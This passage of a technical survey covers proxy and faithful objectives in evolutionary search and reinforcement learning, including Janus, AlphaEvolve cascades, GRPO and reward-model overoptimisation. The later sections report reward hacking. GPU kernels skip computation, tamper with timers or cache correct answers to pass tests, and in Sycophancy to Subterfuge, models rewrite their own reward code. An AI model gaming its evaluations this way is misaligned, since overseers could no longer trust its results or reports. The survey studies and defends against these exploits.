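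Ulmer and colleagues compared this method with plain evolution and with screening of a fixed 70 offspring, using functions of ten variables and 100 runs of each method. Adjusting the number clearly sped up progress on the sphere function and one other smooth function, but helped only slightly on the Rosenbrock function. In another test, they added random noise to the faithful scores between evaluations 1,000 and 2,000, and again between 3,000 and 4,000. The program reduced the surrogate's role when the noise began. However, Jin and Rasheed also report a later test of adaptive screening by Gräning on the sphere function, whose results they call "not that successful".

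Exploitation, unlike noise, can leave the ranking of candidates intact. Suppose that all 35 tested candidates are logic gates that depend on stored charge, and that the surrogate correctly ranks the less bad ones above the worse ones. The surrogate earns the full 160 points on the ranking measure although every gate is useless. In screening, this does limited damage because the search still selects parents by their faithful scores. In an alternating schedule, the ranking measure would send the search back to the proxy just when the search needed correction. The surrogate's error in points would show the problem at once, so a schedule that guards against exploits needs both measures.

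### Switching when candidates are unfamiliar

Both of these measures need new faithful scores, so neither can detect a problem during a proxy phase. Measuring how similar the current candidates are to those with known faithful scores requires no new evaluations. Tzruia, Halperin and colleagues (2023), in *Fitness Approximation through Machine Learning*, use this similarity as one of four conditions for switching between two modes. In one mode, every candidate gets a faithful score. In the other, a fixed percentage of each generation gets one, and a simple linear model scores the rest.

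Under the similarity condition, the search can use the model when the population is close enough to the candidates in the model's training data, and returns to full faithful scoring when it is not. A second condition requires the model's error on known candidates left out of its training to be below a threshold. A third requires the training data to reach a certain size, after which the search never returns to full faithful scoring. The last requires the best score to have stopped improving, but Tzruia and colleagues found that the population then tended to stay where it was.

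They evolved strategies for three simulated games, with 20 runs at each setting. The faithful score came from playing many games with each strategy. Each blackjack strategy played 100,000 games, which took 21 seconds on average. They used the similarity condition for blackjack and for a game with a cliff and a roaming monster, and the error condition for a game about crossing a frozen lake.

| Game | Cheapest setting with no significant loss | Next cheaper setting |
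|---|---|---|
| Blackjack | 60% of the faithful evaluations in a full run | 40%, with a small but significant loss |
| Frozen lake | 87% | 50%, with a large loss |
| Cliff and monster | 82% | 63%, with a significant loss |

All three games needed well over half of the faithful evaluations, in line with the earlier advice, although these percentages count candidates, not whole generations. Twenty runs could also be too few to detect a small loss. The condition for switching may not have mattered most. On the frozen lake, a much older method had no significant loss with 80% of the evaluations, without ever switching modes. It estimates a candidate's score by averaging its parents' scores. Tzruia and colleagues do not report a comparison of the four conditions on the same game, so their results can't be used to rank them.

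A similarity test would detect an exploit that looks unlike anything tested before, such as Krcah's somersaulting towers in a population of short creatures, but would miss one that differs from a legitimate solution by one small change. A blackjack strategy in this study is a list of 200 zeros and ones. If half of the entries are ones, changing one of those to a zero leaves the similarity at 0.995, far above the threshold of 0.9. A logic gate that lacks one connection would probably go undetected for the same reason.

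Tzruia and colleagues' program returns the best candidate among those with a faithful score, so a high predicted score alone can't make a candidate the final answer. They also noticed that when a generation mixed predicted and faithful scores and the model's predictions were too low, the few candidates with faithful scores seemed to be selected repeatedly and take over the search.

Some surrogates can estimate their own uncertainty. Jin and Rasheed describe training several networks and using their average prediction only if they roughly agree. This check can be applied to each candidate and needs no extra faithful scores. But networks trained on the same incomplete data can make the same mistake, and a physics simulator with a flaw in its simulated floor gives no measure of uncertainty.

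### Waiting for stagnation, and alternating by the clock or by chance

Some schedules switch to the faithful objective only after the search has converged under the proxy. If the proxy will be refitted, this is a reasonable way to find false optima, because the search ends at one and the faithful score then corrects the proxy at that point. If the proxy is fixed, waiting for convergence gives an exploit enough time to displace every honest solution. Waiting for stagnation is therefore the least suitable of these conditions for removing exploits when the proxy is fixed.

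Alternating at fixed intervals avoids the wait, but the intervals can be too long. Jin and Sendhoff describe an earlier scheme that rescored only the fittest candidate every 50 generations and then retrained the proxy network. The network misled the search when the faithful objective had a complicated landscape. Jin's survey adds that a fixed interval can make the search oscillate strongly when the proxy has large errors. One would expect this if the population moves towards a false optimum in each proxy phase and away from it in each faithful phase.

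The interval between switches matters even when the faithful fraction stays the same. Eighty proxy generations followed by 20 faithful ones have the same faithful fraction as ten cycles of eight and two. Suppose an exploit appears at the start in one of 100 candidates, with the growth rates of the two-type model. Under the first schedule, the honest solutions die out long before the 80 proxy generations end. With ten cycles, the exploit makes up about 2% of the population at the end. More switches are therefore safer for a given budget, as long as each faithful phase is long enough to have an effect and the program rescores the survivors each time.

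Choosing the objective at random in each generation also keeps most intervals short. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) did this in *A Surrogate-Assisted Controller for Expensive Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, with populations of ten policies that controlled simulated robots. Their method combines evolution with reinforcement learning, and its surrogate is the critic, a network that reinforcement learning already trains to predict future reward. Each generation had a 60% chance of using the critic to score the whole population; otherwise, every policy ran in the simulator. The chance that ten generations in a row use the surrogate is about 0.6% at that setting, and about 11% if the probability is raised to 80%.

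Wang and colleagues counted how many simulated time steps each method needed to reach a target score on six tasks, averaged over six runs. Random alternation reduced the steps needed on every task when added to a standard hybrid method, for example from 3.6 million to 0.8 million for a walking robot. When added to a more advanced method, it reduced the steps on four tasks but increased them on the other two, doubling them for a swimming robot. Raising the surrogate's share from 20% towards 80% generally sped up learning, although the highest share slightly lowered the final score.

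These results suggest that a faithful fraction of 40% or less can work, at least when the surrogate learns continually from new experience. They also depended on a safeguard that kept the policy with the best faithful score in the population through the surrogate's generations. When Wang and colleagues removed this safeguard on two tasks, scores rose quickly at first and then fell sharply. They suspect that the critic misjudged the best policies, which then dropped out of the population. They did not examine whether the policies that replaced them exploited the critic.

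The safeguard keeps an honest solution available until the faithful objective returns, which is what a later correction needs most. It takes up one place in the population and requires no faithful evaluations. It can't help before the first faithful generation, or if no honest solution has appeared by then.

### Schedules that change the difficulty

Incremental evolution changes the fitness function as the population evolves, so it needs a schedule. Fukunaga's *Application of an Incremental Evolution Technique to Spacecraft Design Optimization* defines a schedule as a series of fitness functions, ending with the intended one, and the number of generations to spend on each. The best schedule reaches a given quality with the least computation. Fukunaga doubts that a general method exists for finding it, and warns that a bad schedule can be worse than using the intended function throughout.

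Fukunaga tested schedules with one switch on the design of a small probe that NASA planned to drop onto Mars. The search chose the probe's length and diameter, and fitness was the depth it reached in the soil divided by its length. Each run had 50 candidates and 100 generations. He changed the hardness of the simulated soil for the first 30 generations, then restored the intended value. Over 30 runs of each version, starting with the softest soil gave significantly better designs than using the intended soil throughout, and starting with very hard soil gave significantly worse ones.

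The soft-soil simulation made the task easier, but it took no less computation and was no less accurate than the intended one. Because the search had only two variables, Fukunaga could plot the scores of designs across the whole space. The best designs were in about the same place for every soil, but in hard soil many designs that failed to penetrate at all were scattered among the good ones. Soft soil removed most of these failures and gave the search a smoother path to the best designs. He concludes that the early function should be easier to search than the intended one and have its best solutions nearby.

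A proxy with a serious exploit fails the first of those conditions, since its best solution is far from the best faithful one. Smoothing such a proxy would only lead the search to the exploit sooner. Fukunaga suggests checking both conditions before a run by scoring a sparse sample of designs. This could reveal a proxy that is wrong across a wide region, but a few dozen samples would probably miss a narrow exploit that selection would later find.

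Fukunaga switched at generation 30 because his earlier experiments with Andrew Kahng had worked best with an early switch. An early switch also gives exploits less time to spread, but those experiments varied task difficulty and did not test this. Jason Lohn and colleagues compared similar schedules in *A Comparison of Dynamic Fitness Schedules for Evolutionary Design of Amplifiers*. Their schedules varied how strict the requirements for a circuit were, but not the accuracy of the simulation.

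## Using the proxy only to choose what gets the faithful test

Exploits can multiply during a schedule's proxy phases, no matter how it times its switches. Screening has no proxy phase, because a candidate can't become a parent until the faithful objective has scored it. Several recent systems in which a language model writes programs use some form of screening, since the model can write candidates much faster than a simulator can test them.

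### What the faithful test blocks

Suppose an exploit has a proxy score p of 0.95 and a faithful score f of 0.10, and the worst member of the population has an f of 0.40. In a proxy generation of an alternating schedule, the exploit outranks nearly everything and leaves several offspring, most of which are also exploits. Under screening, it gets a faithful test, scores below the worst member and leaves no offspring. The next offspring come from the same kind of parents as before, so exploits are no more common among them, however wrong the proxy is.

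An exploit that deceives the faithful test, however, enters the population and breeds like any other candidate.

Exploits that the faithful test does expose still use up tests. Suppose each round produces N offspring and tests the k with the highest p, and that a share u of the offspring are exploits that outrank every honest candidate. The share of tests spent on exploits is then about

u × N / k,

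up to a maximum of 1. With 100 offspring and five tests, exploits that make up 3% of the offspring take 60% of the tests. At 5%, they take nearly all of them and the search stalls. A search that tests a smaller share of its offspring saves more, but it also tolerates fewer exploits.

Screening also loses good candidates with a low p, unless the proxy improves or the search sometimes ignores the proxy's ranking. An alternating schedule would score those candidates in a faithful generation.

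### A frozen proxy for a glowing protein

In *Janus*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show what happens when a search runs without a faithful test. They used published measurements of how brightly variants of green fluorescent protein glow. They trained a proxy on variants close to the natural protein, froze it, and used it to guide a search across a much wider range of variants. As the selected variants moved away from the training data, their proxy scores rose to about 5.6 while their measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

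Liu and colleagues describe this as exploitation. The proxy lacked data far from the natural protein, and a similar flaw gave Jin and Sendhoff's network its false minimum.

Screening would have prevented the population's decline, because a variant dimmer than the existing members could not have joined. But the search would probably have spent many tests on dim proteins. Liu and colleagues did not run their own method on this problem, so the experiment is evidence of the danger but does not show that the remedy works.

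### How Janus chooses what to test

Janus, a system built by Liu and colleagues, evolves two populations of programs: candidate solutions to an engineering problem, and proxies that predict how well those solutions will perform. A language model writes both. It uses a description of the problem to write each proxy with equations and thresholds that make physical sense, and Janus then fits the proxy's adjustable numbers to scores from past faithful tests.

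Liu and colleagues used a language model to write the proxy because faithful scores are scarce. In a preliminary test, they compared how well several proxies, given the results of 12 network simulations, could predict the number of simultaneous senders that would cause congestion in eight other networks. The language model's proxy was off by half a step on average, where a step is the gap between one tested sender count and the next. The best of five conventional models was off by about two steps.

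In outline, the search runs as follows.

```
repeat until the budget of faithful tests runs out:
    choose one of several separate populations
    at set intervals:
        take the waiting program with the highest acquisition score,
            or write a new program that no proxy has ranked
        run the faithful test
        add the program to the population if it is valid
    at other set intervals:
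        write a new proxy, fit it to past faithful scores,
            and keep it if it ranks past programs well
    otherwise:
        write a new program from parents in the population
        score it with the proxies and add it to the waiting list
    after each batch of new faithful scores:
        refit the proxies and rescore the waiting list
return the valid program with the best faithful score
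```

Before there are any usable proxies, every new program gets a faithful test. Programs in the queue for that test can't be parents, so a high proxy score moves a program forward in the queue but gives it no offspring.

Janus judges a proxy mainly by whether its highest-ranked programs include the ones that are truly best. Accuracy on mediocre programs matters less, since few of them will get a test. Janus also groups similar programs into regions and tracks how well each proxy's recommendations turn out in each region. If n of a proxy's recommendations in a region have had faithful tests, its record there gets a weight of

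n / (n + κ),

and its general ranking score gets the rest. The constant κ sets how quickly the record takes over. With κ at 4, four tests give the record half of the weight and 12 give it three quarters. A proxy that keeps recommending exploits in one region therefore loses influence there, which should reduce the number of wasted tests.

The acquisition score decides which waiting program to test next. For a program x, it is

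w_q × v(x) × s(x) + w_u × v(x) × σ(x) + w_n × η(x).

Here v(x) is the predicted probability that x is valid, s(x) is its predicted quality, σ(x) is the proxies' uncertainty about it, and η(x) is how much it differs from the programs in the population. The three weights set the balance between these terms.

Suppose the weights on quality, uncertainty and novelty are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and two programs each have a 90% chance of being valid. The first resembles earlier programs and has a predicted quality of 0.8, an uncertainty of 0.1 and a novelty of 0.1, which gives it an acquisition score of about 0.47. The second is unusual, with a predicted quality of 0.6, an uncertainty of 0.4 and a novelty of 0.8. It scores about 0.51, so it gets the test even though its predicted quality is lower.

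Testing unfamiliar programs produces data where a proxy like the one for the protein would be wrong. But the formula doesn't filter out exploits. If all the proxies score one too high with high confidence, it is tested first and uses up one faithful test, and the result then helps correct the proxies.

A program that every proxy underrates would never get the faithful test, so Janus periodically runs that test on newly written programs without ranking them first. An underrated program's chance of being tested then depends on how often the language model writes programs like it.

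### Results on five design tasks

Liu and colleagues compared Janus with a similar evolutionary search that uses no proxies. They ran each method three times on each of five tasks and counted the faithful tests needed to reach 99% of the improvement that the proxy-free search eventually achieved.

| What the program controls or designs | Tests without proxies | Tests with Janus |
|---|---|---|
| Fast charging of a battery | 82 | 32 |
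| A queue of packets in a busy network | 222 | 100 |
| An optical device that separates two wavelengths | 48 | 40 |
| Feed rates and cooling in a chemical reactor | 15 | 3 |
| Deliveries of perishable goods to eight retailers | 29 | 5 |

The average reduction was 59.1%, ranging from 16.7% for the optical device to 82.8% for the deliveries. Janus also had a better average final result on every task. The counts for the last two tasks are uncertain because each method had only three runs, and one lucky early program could account for most of the difference between 15 tests and three.

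Screening didn't help with every proxy. Another method in the comparison used a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model, to predict a program's score from a numerical summary of its code. It did worse than the proxy-free search on four of the five tasks. Liu and colleagues suggest that programs with similar code can behave very differently. The faithful test kept bad programs out of the population, but screening evidently used too many tests on the wrong programs.

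A third method asked a language model to predict each score directly from up to 50 earlier programs. It improved more slowly than Janus on all five tasks and used about eight times as many tokens (units of text a language model processes) per faithful test. Liu and colleagues compare it only with Janus, so it's unclear whether it was better than using no proxy.

Janus's performance also depends on the language model. With a weaker model on the battery task, it trailed the proxy-free search on average over the run but finished ahead.

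To see which parts of Janus mattered, Liu and colleagues removed or replaced them one at a time on two tasks. The table gives the final improvement over the starting program.

| Version | Network queue | Optical device |
|---|---|---|
| Full Janus | 6.0% | 656% |
| No evolution of proxies | 5.2% | 430% |
| One proxy instead of several | 5.1% | 341% |
| Proxies chosen by their ranking of all programs | 5.8% | 405% |
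| No updates from each proxy's record | 4.9% | 383% |

Every change lowered the average result on both tasks, though the results for the optical device varied a lot between runs. Evolving the proxies also improved how well they ranked 40 later programs that were not used to fit them. On a measure where 1 means the top three were chosen and ordered perfectly, scores rose from 0.69 to 0.97 for the battery, from 0 to 0.69 for the network queue and from 0.61 to 0.92 for the optical device.

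These results all measure efficiency and ranking. Liu and colleagues did not count how many exploits the faithful test rejected. They also did not test a version in which programs could become parents based on their proxy scores, which would be needed to compare screening with alternation. The experiments therefore show that screening can be efficient with good proxies, but the argument that it blocks exploits rests on how the algorithm works.

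The faithful tests on these tasks were approximations. The battery score came from simulating 30 charging cycles and using a formula to predict the battery's lifetime from early wear. Charging a physical cell 100 times takes about four days. A charging program that exploited the lifetime formula would pass Janus's faithful test and enter the population.

### Cheap tests before expensive ones in AlphaEvolve

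Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe an optional "evaluation cascade" in AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs with language models. The cascade is a series of increasingly difficult tests, and a new program moves to the next test only if it did well enough on all the earlier ones. A small-scale first run removes faulty programs before the main tests begin.

The proxy tests in a cascade reject solutions that score low. A solution that exploits one of these tests scores high on it, so only a later test can catch the exploit. The cascade is therefore no more faithful than its last test.

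Novikov and colleagues also used checks outside the search. To find a rule for assigning computing jobs to machines, they scored candidates in a simulator built from past workloads, then tested the best one on recent workloads that the search had not used. After Google deployed the rule, measurements confirmed the simulated gain, an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. When changing low-level code, the system compared every candidate with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

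These are good safeguards for the final answer, but Novikov and colleagues don't report how many programs each stage rejected or whether any were exploits. They removed several parts of AlphaEvolve to measure their value, but they didn't remove the cascade.

A cascade may also let a program that fails a later stage keep a score and become a parent, so it does not always screen strictly. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, recommends giving a program that passes four of five correctness tests a score of 0.8, so that the search can build on it. It also recommends penalties as large as −100,000 to prevent reward hacking, another term for exploitation.

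The two recommendations are in tension. Partial credit helps the search repair a nearly correct program, but it also lets the search build new programs from one that failed a test. The architecture described in Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* reduces this risk by measuring performance only once a program is correct. A program that runs ten times faster because it skips part of its task may then get credit for passing four tests out of five, but none for its speed.

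How much a cascade protects also depends on its thresholds. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) describes one for evolving the instructions given to a language model that grades other AI systems. The first stage ran each candidate twice on one example, and the second ran it five times on each of 15 examples. Candidates needed a score above 0.01 to move on. The first stage took less than 3% as many runs as the second and filtered out broken instructions, but almost any that worked at all would have passed.

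### A cascade measured against full testing

In *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared a cascade with full testing. They evolved scaffolds, programs that coordinate a language model's calls and tool use, on four sets of 300 tasks. The cascade scored each scaffold on 20% of the tasks and tested it on the rest only if its score reached a threshold meant to select the top quarter. They used two evolution systems, with three runs per setting and 80 proposals in each run.

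| Evolution system | Method | Average score on new tasks | Share of the full testing budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve | Cascade | 0.695 | 47% |
| ShinkaEvolve | Full testing | 0.697 | 84% |
| AdaEvolve | Cascade | 0.701 | 56% |
| AdaEvolve | Full testing | 0.709 | 99% |

Full testing used less than its whole budget because scaffolds that failed to run used none of it. The cascade roughly halved the amount of testing and lowered the average score very slightly, though individual results varied. On one set of reading questions with AdaEvolve, it scored 0.820, compared with 0.884 for full testing. If exactly a quarter of the scaffolds had gone on to the full test, the cascade would have used 40% of the budget. It used more with AdaEvolve, probably because later scaffolds were better than the earlier ones that had set the threshold.

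Luo and colleagues also found that small scoring errors matter when partial and full scores are stored in the same archive. They replayed earlier runs, scoring the first ten scaffolds on all 300 tasks and the others on 60 tasks chosen to be informative. When they compared raw averages, the ten scaffolds that appeared best fell short of the true top ten by 0.0102 on average. When a statistical model first converted the partial scores to the scale of the full test, the shortfall was 0.0043. Comparing raw partial scores with full ones is a milder form of the error a program makes when it keeps a proxy score after switching to the faithful objective.

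Their own method, EvalAlloc, scores most scaffolds on a small shared set of tasks during the search, then tests the leading ones more thoroughly. With ShinkaEvolve, it averaged 0.708 with 44% of the testing budget, and 0.691 without the final tests. A search that received no scores until the final tests reached only 0.678, so choosing carefully at the end could not fully replace feedback during the search.

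None of this measures exploitation. The proxy and the faithful test used the same kind of task, so the proxy score was mainly a noisier version of the faithful score, and a scaffold with a trick that worked on every task would have passed both tests.

### Sampled tests in program repair

GenProg, which once repaired a sorting program by making it return an empty list, originally ran every test on every variant, which was slow for programs with hundreds of tests. In *Designing Better Fitness Functions for Automated Program Repair*, Fast, Le Goues and colleagues (2010) instead scored each variant on a random sample of the tests that the original program passed, plus every test that revealed the bug. GenProg reported a variant as a repair only if it passed its whole sample and then all the remaining tests. On ten programs with 1,206 tests in total, this improved the running time by 81%.

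The full set of tests determines which repair GenProg reports, but not which variants reproduce. A variant that passes its sample and fails the full set keeps its sample score. If a variant breaks one of 100 tests and each sample contains ten tests, it passes 90% of its samples and reproduces almost as well as a correct repair. A variant that breaks 20 of the 100 tests passes only about 10% of its samples.

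Fast and colleagues acknowledged that sampling could mislead the search but found this was not a problem in practice. Each variant gets a new sample every generation, so a variant that benefits from one lucky sample soon loses its advantage. The search also stops at the first variant that passes every test, so it does not need to eliminate the others.

A later version of GenProg, described in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues), worked the same way on a larger scale. It used a sample of the tests to choose parents, and ran the full set only on variants with the highest possible sample score, to decide when to end the search. It repaired 55 of 105 bugs in eight programs with 10,193 tests in total. The computing for all 105 attempts cost $403, or about $7.32 per repair.

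The full set of tests catches every variant that merely had a lucky sample, but not an exploit that every test allows, such as the empty list.

### GPU kernels that deceived the faithful test

Kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors (GPUs), are a natural target for evolution because a computer can check a kernel's output against a reference program and time it. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced a system that combined evolution with language models and claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times. After outsiders failed to reproduce the results, the company admitted that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let kernels avoid the correctness check in some cases, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). The company's own tests had not caught the exploit before the announcement.

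*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system from the same company that screens kernels before running them. In each round, language models write eight kernels, and three language-model checkers look for errors in compilation, memory use and numerical results. The four kernels with the most approvals run on a GPU, and only those enter the archive. The system uses only correct kernels from the archive as examples when it writes new ones.

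The screening stage reduced wasted GPU tests, as intended. It raised the share of working kernels from 55–70% to 80–85% on operations from the forward pass, in which a neural network computes its output.

But the GPU test could also be exploited. The average speedup on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a widely used set of kernel problems, was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times after Lange and colleagues excluded tasks with known flaws. Some kernels had apparent speedups of 50 to 120 times. In some tasks the correct output barely varied or was close to zero, so a kernel could skip most of the computation and still match the reference closely enough. The checkers screened for broken kernels, and a kernel that skips work that looks unnecessary may not be broken. Such kernels passed the GPU test and could then serve as examples for later ones.

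Lange and colleagues repaired the faithful objective by building a new set of tasks that checks each kernel with several inputs and starting conditions. The search still measured speed on only one configuration, and some of the faster kernels lost their advantage on input sizes that the search had not used.

Language models trained by reinforcement learning to write kernels find similar flaws. In *CUDA-L1* (2025), 82 of 250 kernels moved work to a part of the GPU that the timer did not monitor, which contributed to an apparent 18-fold overall speedup. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six other tricks, including a kernel that only copies a result the standard library has already computed. That kernel's output is correct, so comparing it with the reference doesn't expose the trick, but reading the code can.

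In *Kevin* (2025), the evaluator had few honest solutions to reward. A small model often failed to write a correct kernel and called the reference program instead. Answers that did this were probably the only ones that earned any reward, so training strongly reinforced them. The researchers switched to a more capable model, but it still left the hardest operations to the standard library, so they added a check that gave no reward to any kernel that used the library's functions.

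Additional checks can catch many exploits that pass the basic tests. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) combined runtime checks with a language model that reads each kernel's code. Together they rejected 589 kernels written by AI agents, or 14.5% of all submissions. The most common exploit, found in 259 kernels, was to compute at lower precision than the task required and convert the result back. Another 134 kernels altered the functions that measured their running time, and 67 saved a correct answer during the correctness check and returned it during the timed runs.

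These figures count only the exploits that the checks caught. Running the same checks before admitting a kernel to the search's archive would also stop kernels that use those exploits from becoming parents. If the checks ran only at the end, most of the archive might by then depend on the same exploit.

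## Training a neural network on a cheap reward and a costly one

Screening can reject one program without changing the others, but reinforcement learning usually trains a single policy. If that policy has learned an exploit by the time training switches to the faithful objective, there is no exploit-free policy to select instead, as there may be in a population. Training can only reinforce non-exploiting behaviour that the policy still sometimes produces.

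### Eight answers to one question

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common way to train language models, compares several answers to the same question. The policy writes a group of G answers, a reward r scores each one, and answer i gets an advantage of

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

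Suppose 99% of a policy's answers exploit the proxy when training switches to the faithful objective, which scores an honest answer 1 and an exploit 0. A group of eight answers then has about an 8% chance (1 − 0.99^8) of containing at least one honest answer. In the other 92% of groups, every answer scores 0, which is also the mean, so every advantage is zero. *ExTra* (2026) includes a short proof that the reward then gives no gradient, so it does not change the network. Groups of 16, which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025), would raise the chance of at least one honest answer to about 15%.

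Many training runs also penalise the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually an earlier copy of itself. The penalty still applies when all the rewards in a group are equal. If the reference dates from before the policy learned the exploit, the penalty pulls the policy back towards behaviour without the exploit. But DeepSeek replaced its reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. A reference updated during a proxy phase could help preserve the exploit.

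A rare honest answer has a strong effect when it does appear. In a group with one honest answer and seven exploits, the honest answer's advantage is 2.65 and each exploit's is −0.38. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that when rewards are 0 or 1, a group with k honest answers gives a learning signal of

√(k × (G − k)) / G.

This is 0.33 when one answer in eight is honest and 0.5 when half are. Its average over all groups, including those with no signal, is 0.026 when 1% of answers are honest and 0.46 when half are. The correction therefore starts about 18 times slower than it is once half the answers are honest.

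The formula gives the same value when one answer in eight is an exploit as when one in eight is honest, so a proxy phase also slows down as exploits take over. Honest behaviour fades ever more slowly, whereas the honest type in a population can die out. If training changed only the odds between one exploit and one honest behaviour, and the proxy rewarded only the exploit, a faithful phase would need, on average, about as many steps to restore the original odds as the proxy phase had taken to change them. This is only a rough guide, because a real network has far more than one adjustable number.

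*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a remedy in which the training program discards groups with identical rewards and samples new ones. When 1% of answers are honest, it takes about 13 groups, or 104 faithful scores, to get one useful group. In the paper's experiments, GRPO learned only after the researchers enlarged a set of 30 training prompts. They suspect that most groups had ended up with identical rewards, but they did not report how many.

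A graded faithful score makes ties rarer, but it can reinforce exploits when a group contains nothing else. Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, two exploits that score 0.10 and 0.11 get the same advantages as answers that score 0 and 1, so training favours the one that scores slightly higher.

### True quality under a fixed reward model

For tasks such as writing or giving advice, the cheap reward is usually a reward model, trained on human judgements of which of two answers is better. Gao and colleagues measured what happens when training relies on a fixed reward model for too long. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) as the faithful objective. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of these to train proxies, which were smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3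 billion parameters. They then trained policies on the proxies and tracked both the proxy score and the faithful score.

The proxy score kept rising, while the faithful score rose at first and then fell. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's answers have shifted from those it gave before training. For reinforcement learning, the faithful score, measured from its starting value, closely followed

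d × (α − β × ln d),

where α and β depend on the reward model. This curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far from the start. Gao and colleagues also found that without a penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to the steps. A run whose true quality peaks at step 1,000 would therefore lose its whole gain by about step 2,700, if the formula holds that far.

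Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher faithful scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models predicted preferences hardly better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the initial policy had the same effect on the faithful score as stopping early. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues gave no explicit formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. A designer needs such a formula to decide how many human judgements to buy.

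Simple, normally distributed noise alone cannot explain the fall in the faithful score, but the experiment did not identify any particular trick behind it. *Cooper* (2025) reports a similar collapse on mathematics problems, where correct answers are known. With a fixed reward model, accuracy on a standard test dropped from 58% to below 52% around step 120, just as the training reward jumped to nearly its maximum of 1. When the researchers kept updating the reward model alongside the policy, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy did not collapse, but its peak of 58.05% was barely higher than with the fixed model.

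### Refreshing the reward model between rounds

Instead of updating the reward model continuously, developers often do it in rounds. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of the following procedure:

1. The current policy writes two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a faithful reward model with 7 billion parameters picks the better one.
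2. The researchers train a new proxy reward model, with 70 million parameters in most runs, on these comparisons.
3. They train a policy with 410 million parameters on the proxy for 6,000 steps.

The researchers repeated most versions with eight random seeds. The gap between the proxy and faithful scores narrowed from round to round, but most methods improved little after the third round. Some over-optimisation remained after the fourth round in every version. In the first round, the faithful score fell below its starting level when the policy had moved far from its initial behaviour, but in the fourth it stayed positive at the same distance in all the versions that restarted from the original policy.

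Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. By the fourth round, that meant up to 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000, so part of the benefit came from more data. But a reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 also did much better than the first one, which was trained on the same amount of data. This is good evidence that comparisons drawn from the current policy help correct the proxy.

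The choice of policy at the start of each round mattered as much as the data.

| Starting policy in each round | Result |
|---|---|
| The original policy, from before any reinforcement learning | The most reliable, with the best final scores |
| A blend of the last round's initial and final policies | Steady improvement on average, but no recovery in runs that had strongly over-optimised |
| The latest policy | Over-optimised again in round two; average faithful score never above zero in rounds three and four |

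The policy that continued from round to round did not recover, even though its reward model was refreshed each time. Wolf and colleagues suggest that long training had made its answers too uniform, which would leave too few better answers to reinforce, much as in the group of eight exploits. Starting again from the original policy and keeping only the better reward model avoids this problem, but it also discards any useful skills the exploiting policy had learned.

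However, a repaired reward may not stay reliable under longer training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that policies trained from scratch on repaired rewards gave near-optimal results in traffic control, blood glucose management and pandemic response. But when the researchers trained the glucose policy for many more steps than they had used during the repair, its performance deteriorated, which a test at the original length would not have shown.

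### DeepSeek's opposite order

In the last round of reinforcement learning for its R1 model, DeepSeek reversed the order of a staged schedule by leaving the more exploitable objective until the end. For the first 1,300 of 1,700 steps, the reward came from fixed rules, such as comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running code on test cases. DeepSeek added general instructions and reward models trained on preferences only for the final 400 steps.

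The reason *DeepSeek-R1* gives is that more steps with the preference reward may lead to reward hacking. In a supplementary experiment, the helpfulness reward model's score rose while performance on Codeforces, a series of programming contests, fell. The paper attributes this to biases in the reward model. Training for helpfulness could also have reduced programming skill without any exploit, since a Codeforces score doesn't measure helpfulness.

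In this case, the objective that took less computation was also the more faithful one. Checking a mathematical answer takes little computation and is hard to exploit, but no simple rule can judge whether advice is helpful. DeepSeek also trained a related model, R1-Zero, for 10,400 steps on rule-based rewards alone, and its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because a policy trained at that scale tends to exploit them and retraining them takes a lot of computation. It therefore limited how long the policy trained on a reward model, rather than planning to refresh one repeatedly.

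This choice is reasonable given the curve that Gao and colleagues found, in which true quality rises before it falls. But the right number of steps depends on the reward model, and the paper does not compare 400 steps with other lengths or test the opposite order. Because this training ends with the preference reward, no later phase can remove an exploit learned in the last 400 steps.

DeepSeek also lowered the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the answers are, from 1 to 0.7 for this round, because higher values made the text incoherent. A lower temperature makes rare choices rarer. If an honest answer depends on one choice between two words, a policy that picks the honest word 1% of the time at temperature 1 picks it about 0.14% of the time at 0.7. A faithful phase at that temperature would have much less honest behaviour to reinforce.

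### Switching to the faithful reward after hacking has begun

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that allowed increasingly serious exploits. The models occasionally went on to rewrite the code that calculated their own reward. Retraining a model not to exploit the earlier tasks made this tampering less common but did not eliminate it.

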